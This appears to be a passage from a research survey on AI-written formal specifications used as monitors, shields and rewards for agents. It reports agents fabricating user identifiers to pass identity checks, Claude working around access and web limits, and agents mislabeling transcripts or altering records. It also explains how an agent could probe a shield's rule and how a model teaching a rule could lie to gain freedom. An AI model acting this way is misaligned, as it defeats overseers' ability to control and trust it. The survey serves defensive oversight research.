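A specification is too strong if it rejects correct cases and too weak if it accepts wrong ones. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that most earlier benchmarks gave a single verdict of correct or incorrect, which does not distinguish these two errors. Researchers also disagree on what "complete" means. Agarwal and colleagues use it for a specification that accepts everything that is right, while others use it for one that rejects everything that is wrong.

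A program verifier can't replace these tests, because it proves that a program meets its contract, and a contract that requires very little is easy to meet. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that should return a shortest list from a given collection. The model's contract required the returned list to have the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection. The program passed verification, although the contract would also have allowed it to return a made-up list of that length.

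### Tests with right and wrong answers

Agarwal and colleagues asked six models to write contracts for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. The models worked as agents, with up to $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem, and could run the verifier on three sample cases. The hidden tests contained, on average, 158 cases that the contract should accept and 76 that it should reject. Many of the cases it should reject came from "hacks", inputs that contestants write to make each other's solutions fail.

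In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) asked models to write only postconditions, for 420 functions from 121 open-source Python and Java projects. The correct cases were runs of the original function on the project's own tests. For the wrong cases, they broke each function in about 24 ways, and a set of postconditions had to catch every broken version.

The table shows how many specifications accepted every correct case, how many of those also rejected every wrong case, and what share of the first group was too weak because it accepted at least one wrong case.

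| Task | Model | Accepts all correct cases | Also rejects all wrong cases | Too weak, among the first group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contest problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% | 6% |
| contest problems | GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% | 25% |
| contest problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% | 13% |
| real projects | GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 47% |
| real projects | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 67% |

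Without the wrong cases, GPT-5.3 Codex would have looked almost as good as Gemini. The three sample cases given to the agents were all correct, so the agents had no warning when a contract was too weak. The two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because contest problem statements are precise, code comments rarely are, and the second study used older models.

Many of the rejections on real projects came from misuse of the specification language rather than misunderstanding. Zhang and Zhai found such misuse in 54% of the 50 sets of postconditions they examined that failed on correct code. Another 34% required behavior that neither the code nor its documentation supported. Giving Claude a short guide to the language raised its share of sets that accept all correct cases from 62.9% to 81.4%, but the share that also caught every broken version rose only to 28.3%. Zhang and Zhai also examined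 50 weak sets, and in 78% of them the postconditions constrained the function's return value too loosely, for instance by checking only its type or rough range.

*Beyond Postconditions* (2025) describes a similar bias towards simple postconditions that constrain the output and leave out what the function assumes about its input. Weak postconditions can still be useful. *Intent Formalization* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which model-written postconditions caught one in eight real bugs in a large collection from Java projects. That rate is decent for a bug finder but too low for a monitor, which would miss seven in eight violations.

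A model can also solve a problem and still fail to specify it. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex could solve 153 of 187 contest problems in Python even though it had written a wrong contract for each. A contract has to exclude every wrong answer, while a program needs only one method that gives the right answer. The model also judged its own contracts unreliably, passing 49 of 191 faulty ones as correct.

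### Proofs of equivalence to a reference

A contract can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs. If somebody has written a reference contract, a verifier can try to prove the new contract equivalent to it. Wang and colleagues did this for *VerusEval*, with 13,716 attempts at 762 tasks by five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4. The verifier accepted 7,081 usable attempts. Tests rejected 23.6% of these, and 67.1% passed every available test. Of those that passed, the verifier could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference. Some of the others may also be equivalent, because a failed proof attempt doesn't establish a difference.

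To find out what the tests miss, Wang and colleagues strengthened or weakened conditions in correct contracts and reran the tests. The tests caught 391 of 394 contracts with too strong a precondition and 334 of 415 with too weak a postcondition, but none of the 72 with too strong a postcondition. The correct outputs in the tests all came from one reference program, and the researchers had strengthened the postconditions only in ways that this program already satisfied. For example, if several answers are acceptable and the program always returns the smallest, a contract that requires the smallest will pass every test but reject other correct programs.

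A specification can be proved equivalent to a reference and still be wrong, because the reference itself may be wrong. In *CLEVER* (2025), a benchmark of 161 short programming problems, a model must write a specification in Lean and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference. The best result in the original evaluation was 3 out of 161. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the test with newer agents, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 67 over three rounds of prompts. They also concluded that 80 of the 161 references were wrong, and the benchmark's creators agreed in every case. In 15 of the 80, the reference said "P and Q" where the rule was "if P, then Q". That mistake would turn "if the list is empty, return zero" into "the list is empty and the result is zero", which is false for every non-empty list.

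Of the 80 problems with a sound reference, Claude proved its specification equivalent to the reference for 65. For 13 more, its specification was a defensible reading of the description but differed from the reference. Most differences concerned inputs at the edge of what the description covered. Sosso and colleagues then asked Claude to write all the admissible readings of 105 problems. It produced 290 specifications, of which 15 matched the reference. These problems resemble the trace rsa, which the policy sentence does not cover and about which two careful readers can disagree.

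Claude succeeded on 159 of the 161 problems, or 98.8%, if a defensible reading counts as success. That figure depends on the agent's own judgment. Sosso and colleagues inspected its reasoning and found it reliable, but GPT-5.3 Codex passed 49 faulty contracts, which is a reason to expect some undetected errors. The problems are also small. Claude's true accuracy on them is probably far closer to 98.8% than to the benchmark's score of 41.6%.

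Scores that require proofs also depend on how well a model can prove things. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications for 164 problems from the same source as *CLEVER*'s. A specification counted only if a model could prove that it accepts each correct case. Gemini 3 Pro got the highest score, 28%. But when experts wrote the specifications, the best prover completed these proofs for 30% of the problems, so a perfect specification writer could hardly have scored much higher. *VERINA* (2025), another Lean benchmark, also starts with proofs but falls back on tests. According to Sosso and colleagues, the proofs rarely determine the result.

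### What the model takes as the right answer

In practice, a model often sees a program along with the description, and the program may be wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 incorrect C programs and their requirements, without saying the programs were incorrect. A faithful contract should make such a program fail verification. For each model, the researchers could classify the contract as faithful for only about a quarter of the programs, with GPT-5.5 highest at 26.0%. The real share may be higher, because the models ran with their reasoning mode off and 42% of GPT-5.5's well-formed contracts could not be classified.

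Of 1,730 well-formed contracts, 185 let the incorrect program pass. Of these, 74 were too weak, and in the other 111 the model had written the program's mistake into the contract. Verification does little to discourage this, because a contract that mirrors the code is easy to prove. On correct programs, the three models therefore produced more provable contracts from the code alone (22.7%) than from the code and the requirement together (18.5%).

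A model that drafts the approval rule from both the policy and an agent's past logs could make the same mistake. If the agent has often sent files based on an old approval, a rule that treats approval as permanent will fit the logs better than the real rule does.

A test oracle is the part of a software test that decides whether the output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a language model writes an oracle or acts as one. For each study, the review records what someone would cite to defend the oracle's verdict.

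| What the verdict rests on | Studies |
|---|---|
| a written specification | 35 |
| the program's present behavior | 17 |
| the model's own knowledge | 17 |
| criteria from a person | 7 |
| another implementation | 5 |
| an earlier version of the program | 2 |

In 42 of the 83 studies, the oracle uses no specification. The test doesn't show what a verdict was based on. Mughal and Bilal give the example of a function that should report that 1900 was not a leap year. An oracle that treats the program's current behavior as correct will detect later changes, but if the program already gets 1900 wrong, the oracle will accept the wrong answer. Similarly, a verdict on rsa could be based on the policy sentence, the logs, or text about offices in the model's training data.

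The counts are approximate, since two rounds of coding gave different sources for roughly one study in six. The review also doesn't measure which source leads to the fewest errors. The studies provide limited evidence on this, because most judged an oracle by how closely it resembled a known one, not by whether it caught deliberately inserted faults.

### Rules for agents

*AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a language for rules that a monitor enforces while an agent runs. Each rule names an event, the conditions to check and the response, such as stopping the agent. OpenAI's o1 was given a tenth of 750 risky cases and wrote 25 rules for an agent that runs code. The rules stopped 87.3% of the remaining cases. o1's ten rules for a simulated household robot stopped 95.6% of risky tasks, and its traffic rules prevented five of eight violations by a simulated car.

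Some of these rules were too weak. A rule meant to protect critical system files covered only the files in the examples. Others were too strong, such as a rule against dangerous pouring that banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. Counting stopped risks gives overly strong rules a better score. The paper also reports a "recall" of 71.0% for the robot, using harmless versions of the tasks, but it attributes the shortfall to missed dangers, so it's unclear what the number measures. Rules that people wrote by hand stopped every hazardous robot task and reduced success on safe tasks only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

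Models also write access rules, which state who may do what with which data. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that a model working in a single step got wrong 62.5% of the policies meant to deny access. When access depended on ownership, 60% of its rules lacked the ownership condition. A typical error turns "the assigned nurse" into anyone whose role is nurse. A missing condition makes a permission allow too much or a prohibition forbid too much, as in the ban on pouring. Automatic checks for these known errors removed all of them on the test set, but this is little evidence about errors that nobody has listed yet.

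Having a model check a specification against its source text can catch many mistakes. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a model judges whether the original sentence states each extracted rule. The best judge found 94.6% of 650 errors that the researchers had inserted, and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the correct rules. The judge and a set of fixed checks together found 26 of 31 real errors, and sent 75 of 714 sentences to a person for review. In the most common real error, the extraction recorded a permission or duty only as a containment (a statement that one thing belongs to another), so the judge had no rule to assess. The researchers wrote the fixed checks for this case.

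Even an accurately translated rule can enforce only what the policy states. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into rules that check an agent's actions before they run. In simulated attacks on a travel agent, the rules let through a planted calendar event because one rule was weaker than the policy clause it came from. In another run, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address that the user had named. A better translation wouldn't have stopped that email, because the written policy didn't forbid it.

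According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), existing approaches typically translate text into rules with a single model call whose output nobody validates. No program can directly check that a rule agrees with the text in every situation, because the text is ambiguous. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) adds a model that criticizes each draft, and its rules cover more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones, though a rule can cover a clause and still get it wrong. *ActGov* (2026) uses records of harmless work to find rules that are too strict and records of successful attacks to find missing conditions.

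### Writing a rule or answering queries about it

None of these studies had one model both write a rule and answer membership queries about it, and then scored the two results against the same target. Chen and colleagues came closest by having GPT-4o both answer queries about textbook exercises and write checking programs for them. But the learners also had an exact equivalence teacher, and nobody scored the programs as specifications, so the results don't show which method is more accurate.

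Writing a specification takes far fewer model calls than learning one. An agent that tests and rewrites its contract also makes many calls, which narrows the gap, but its number of calls, unlike a learner's, doesn't have to grow with the number of states.

The two methods also expose different errors. Like the checking programs, a written rule avoids slips on long traces, but it also provides no separate answers whose contradictions could reveal a mistake. It also settles open questions without making them visible. Whoever wrote the approval rule would have to notice how it handles late approval, while a learner asks about rsa directly, and the model can reply that it is unsure. Neither method exposes a misreading that the model applies everywhere, such as that approval is permanent.

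It would be easy to ask the model about individual traces and compare its answers with the rule it wrote. Each disagreement would mean that either the answer or the rule is wrong, and a person could then look at that trace. None of these studies measures how many errors this would catch.

Queries can't recover a distinction that is missing from the list of actions. If the list has a single action for "a nurse opens the record", traces can't distinguish the assigned nurse from other nurses, so the learner can't query the difference. Someone has to write the list before the first query, and if a language model writes it, the model can leave out that distinction.

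## When one AI's specification oversees another AI

An engineer can use a learned automaton as a monitor, a shield or a reward. A monitor raises an alarm when an agent's trace breaks the rule. A shield sits between the agent and its tools and blocks a forbidden action before it runs. A reward scores the agent's traces during training, so that the agent does more of whatever scores well. Chen and colleagues envision using the automata that CAPAL learns as shields and rewards.

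### The same error in a monitor, a shield and a reward

If a monitor's rule treats approval as permanent, an agent can send a second confidential file without new approval and the monitor won't flag it. An overly strict rule wastes reviewers' time. Suppose one trace in 1,000 contains a violation, and the monitor catches every violation but also flags 1% of the harmless traces. About ten of every eleven alarms are then false, and reviewers who get used to dismissing false alarms may also dismiss real ones.

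*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) builds a shield automatically from a formal rule about the order of events and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings. The shield doesn't depend on how the agent works internally, which is convenient when the agent is a large neural network. In most of the experiments, agents learned their tasks better with a shield than without one. But a shield enforces its rule even when the rule is wrong. For example, a shield built from the faulty automaton, in which a second reading lifts the ban on sending, blocks the agent's first attempt to send. If the agent then reads the file again, perhaps to find out what went wrong, the shield allows its next attempt.

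A shield that is too strict blocks legitimate work, and the agent may look for another way to finish the task. For example, it might paste the text into a calendar invitation, which may not be on the list of actions that count as sending.

Errors in a reward have less obvious effects. Suppose an agent has to pass on ten confidential files that arrive one at a time. It earns 1 point for each file it sends and loses 0.1 points for each action. It also loses 5 points if the specification forbids the trace. The table gives the agent's total score for three ways of working.

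| Specification in the reward | Approval for every file | One approval at the start | No approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| approval rule | **7.0** | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| permanent approval | 7.0 | **7.9** | 3.0 |
| approval never lifts the ban | 2.0 | 2.9 | **3.0** |

If the reward treats approval as permanent, the agent does best by asking once and then sending everything. The overly strict rule has a worse effect because the penalty is the same with or without approval, so training favors an agent that never asks, and a false alarm in the specification leads to real violations.

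Training can also make a rare violation common if the violation scores better than compliant behavior. If it occurs in one attempt in 1,000 at first and each round of training doubles its odds, it occurs in about half of all attempts after ten rounds and in 99.9% after twenty.

### Why a low average error is not a safety limit

An approximate guarantee holds only for traces drawn from a stated distribution, so it does not cover the traces an agent will choose once the rule blocks what it is trying to do.

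Suppose one candidate plan in 1,000 is a violation that the monitor misses. An agent that searches through N independent candidates will encounter at least one such plan with probability 1 − 0.999^N, which is about 63% for N = 1,000.

| Candidates searched | One missed violation in 1,000 plans | One in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 9.5% |

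An agent that comes across such a plan may not choose it. If the agent's preferences are unrelated to the rule, its final plan is a missed violation only 0.1% of the time. But skipping an approval saves time. If the agent picks the fastest plan that the monitor accepts, and the missed violations are the fastest, its final plan is a missed violation with the probability given in the table.

Picking one of N independent candidates makes any given trace at most N times as common, so an error of ε can grow to at most Nε. To keep the final error to at most 1% with 1,000 candidates, ε has to be no more than one in 100,000. To confirm this by auditing random traces, an author would have to judge about 300,000 without finding a fault.

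A real agent's plans are not independent, because they are variations on a few ideas. This usually makes a search less likely to find any loophole, but once the agent has found one, many of its other plans will use it too.

A shield also gives the agent information, because each time it blocks or permits an action, the agent gets a correct answer to a membership query about the shield's rule. L* recovered the whole approval rule from 17 such answers and one counterexample. An agent that is allowed to keep trying after every block could, in principle, learn the shield's rule in the same way and find where it differs from the written policy.

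### How agents get around restrictions

Sah and Sah (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured how blocking affects an agent's work in simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. Their safety checks stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks without a violation. Agents that finished a task by breaking the rules did so mainly by making up user identifiers to get past a mandatory identity check.

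The two models in this study, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, are small, so their limited ability probably explains part of the low completion rate. Stronger models should complete more tasks safely but also be better at finding ways around a block. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and finds that guarantees from runtime monitoring cover only single steps or short sequences of steps. It rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims, including this one study's result about blocking.

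The made-up identifiers expose a weakness that no learning algorithm can fix. Before an automaton can check a trace, something has to translate each tool call into an action such as r, a or s. If the agent invents an approval number and the translation records it as action a, the trace becomes ras, which even the correct approval rule allows.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds evidence from much stronger models. It reports cases in which the company's model Claude worked around restrictions on data access and limits in one of its own tools. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. In a separate assessment of more serious incidents during security exercises, it found that the models had never departed from the exercises they were given, and had in some cases tried to stop. An agent can therefore end up in a loophole just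 by pursuing its assigned task, without a hostile aim.

Tests on recorded traces don't capture how an agent reacts to being blocked. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), for example, replays recorded attacks through several monitors. The comparison is fair because every monitor gets the same behavior, but detection rates from such tests are best read as rates before the agent adapts.

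### Errors that different models share

An agent may also violate a rule because it misunderstands the rule. If the model that answered the learner's queries misunderstands the rule in the same way, the monitor will miss these violations.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If the first accepts a fraction p₁ of false claims, the second a fraction p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the fraction that both accept is

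p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the additional overlap due to shared errors. Suppose an agent mistakes 10% of forbidden traces for allowed ones, and the specification wrongly allows 5%. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of forbidden traces, so the monitor catches 95% of the traces the agent misjudges. If the agent misjudges every trace the specification wrongly allows, both are wrong on 5%, and the monitor catches only half. With ρ = 0.28, about the average Gorbett and colleagues measured for one way of reading the models' judgments, the monitor catches 77%.

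Using a teacher from a different developer may do very little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open models from five families. With one method of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than their family.

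Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, that models tend to make the same mistakes. They compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. The overlap was larger for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even from different companies. These percentages don't apply to membership queries, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. The relevant measure for such questions is how often both models are wrong at once.

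*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) uses a measure that applies to yes-or-no questions. The measure takes the rate at which two models agree, subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracy alone, and divides the result by its largest possible value. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they agree on 91%, the measure is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of the expected 1%.

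Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. When nine models graded other models' answers, all nine gave higher grades to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model graded a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on a version of the test with known answers (51% compared with 41%). A monitor specified by a model related to the one it monitors may be similarly lenient, though none of these studies tested judgments about traces.

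Contradictions can reveal some of the errors two models share, even when no one knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In their example, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of these they also accept the true claim. The test detects only those 6. If two models both treat approval as permanent, they would accept that ars is allowed and reject that it is forbidden, so the test would miss their shared error.

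### Votes among several teachers

If several models answer each membership query, the learner could take the majority answer. This works well when the models' errors are independent. If nine models were each wrong 10% of the time, the majority would then be wrong on about one query in 1,100, but real panels do much worse than they would if their errors were independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth is

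k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. Kohli measured φ = 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

Many of these questions are ambiguous, and Kohli counts as right whichever answer most of 100 people chose, so some of the models' errors are debatable. Ambiguity can't explain everything, though, because the same calculation gave 5.8 independent votes for human annotators. The ambiguous questions are also the relevant ones for a trace like rsa, where a learner would most want a second opinion.

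Questions about legal rules gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to identify which one from the vote.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that no method of choosing among the models' answers can be right when all of them are wrong. It also shows that measurements on pairs of models don't reveal how often that happens. Suppose three teachers are each wrong on 10% of queries, and every two of them are wrong together on 2%. Both rows of this table fit those numbers:

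| Case | Exactly one wrong | Exactly two wrong | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no query misleads all three | 18% | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| shared errors always mislead all three | 24% | 0% | 2% | 2% |

A learner can make better use of the panel by accepting only unanimous answers and treating every disagreement as "don't know". It then leaves 24% of queries open in both cases, with no wrong answers in the first case and 2% in the second. Learners cope far better with missing answers than with wrong ones, and a person can review the open queries. If all the teachers share a misreading, the learner still accepts it, and it may get less scrutiny than before because the vote was unanimous.

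### A teacher with a stake in the result

A language model might also answer wrongly because of how the specification will be used, for example if the model teaching the rule will later have to work under it. Anthropic has published case studies of agents that pursued their own motives against a user's instructions, such as protecting another model or shaping an evaluation. In some, an agent mislabeled a transcript or altered records. The case studies are meant to make abstract threats concrete, and they don't estimate how common such behavior is. In the security incidents mentioned above, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence.

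The malicious-error model already covers a teacher that lies, so LearnAnyway still finds the exact rule if the counterexamples are correct, with at most one restart per lie. For the approval rule, a person has to supply the counterexamples, so human effort grows with the number of lies to be exposed.

Suppose the teacher has lied about ten traces, each of which comes up once in 10,000 random traces. A person checking random traces would need about 1,000 on average to find the first lie, and another 10,000 to find the last one after finding the other nine. Finding all ten would take about 29,000 traces, or nearly 490 hours at a minute each. If the teacher lied only about traces ten times as rare, finding them all would take about 4,900 hours.

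The teacher can also give infinitely many wrong answers, rather than just ten, by answering every query as if approval were permanent. When a person exposes the lie about ars, LearnAnyway corrects that one trace and returns to the teacher, which then lies about rars, and so on without end. A person who finds one such answer should therefore ask what rule would explain it, and correct the specification directly rather than trace by trace.

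A teacher that wants more freedom for an agent gains most when the specification allows traces it should forbid. When auditing traces in which the agent sends something after a reading, the auditor can therefore skip those that the specification forbids. False prohibitions are more likely to be noticed without an audit, because they interrupt somebody's work. They can still do harm, since people may turn the shield off after enough false alarms.

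### A fixed rule or a model that judges each action

An overseer can have a model judge every action as it happens instead of learning a rule. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a testing environment. When it flags one, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. A finite automaton for this would be hard to write because nobody can list in advance every action sequence that amounts to an escape attempt.

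A fixed rule has several advantages where it applies. People can read it if it is small. The approval rule fits in a three-row table, but a rule with 20 states and 10 actions has 200 transitions, which few people would check carefully. A program can compare two versions of the rule completely, or prove that a violation can never be undone. Running the rule takes very little compute, since each action needs only one table lookup. And if the rule's input comes from a reliable event log, text inside a confidential file can't affect the result, whereas a sentence such as "the manager has already approved this" might mislead a model that reads the file.

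*VIGIL* (2026) checks rules of this type while an agent works, including rules, such as the approval rule, that permit an action only after a specific guard. The paper also cites the theoretical result that a monitor that can only watch a run and stop it can enforce only rules whose violation shows up at a definite point. Such a monitor can enforce "no sending before approval" but not "delete the file eventually", because the agent could always delete it later.

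Some rules also need more than states. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, gives the example of a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling period. The simplest logic for monitors cannot calculate such a rate, so engineers need a richer language or a special encoding.

A fixed rule gives the same verdict on the same trace every time, so its errors are reproducible and easier to correct, but an agent that finds a loophole can use it every time. A model that judges each action may vary in its verdicts. Suppose it misses a certain violation 20% of the time, independently on each occasion. It then catches four out of five uses of a trick that would always get past the fixed rule, but an agent that may try again after each block has an 89% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. If the model instead misapplies the rule consistently, its verdicts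 are as predictable as an automaton's and harder to inspect.

None of this research compares a learned automaton with a judging model on the same agent, so any ranking is partly guesswork. For rules about the order of a few well-recorded events, a fixed rule that a person has checked seems better. A judging model is more useful for questions about content, such as whether an approval refers to this file or another one. An overseer can run both and send disagreements to a person, but the combination will probably help less if the same model, or a closely related one, produced both.

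### Checks that must stay outside the model

The record of events should come from systems that the agent can't write to. For the approval rule, an approval should count only if the approval system confirms that a particular person approved a particular file. This prevents an agent from adding an approval to the trace by claiming to have one.

Someone who knows the intended rule also has to accept the specification, and has to do so more than once, because an agent's traces change when it starts to work under a shield. The author should audit new samples from the agent's actual work, with extra attention to what the agent did after a block, and should repeat the audit after any change to the model, its tools or the list of actions. If the automaton serves as a reward, the author also needs to check traces from during training, because by the end a loophole may have become the agent's normal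 way of working.

A block should have consequences that the agent can't control. If it ends the task and alerts a person, as Anthropic's classifier does, the agent gets one answer about the shield's rule instead of thousands. False alarms become more disruptive, so this approach suits rules that agents rarely have reason to approach.

Some limits don't depend on anyone's verdict about a trace. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after Claude worked around restrictions. Such a limit is crude, and an agent that has to send approved files can't work without a connection. But if the connection is restricted to a few approved recipients, a mistake about ars can expose the file only to them.
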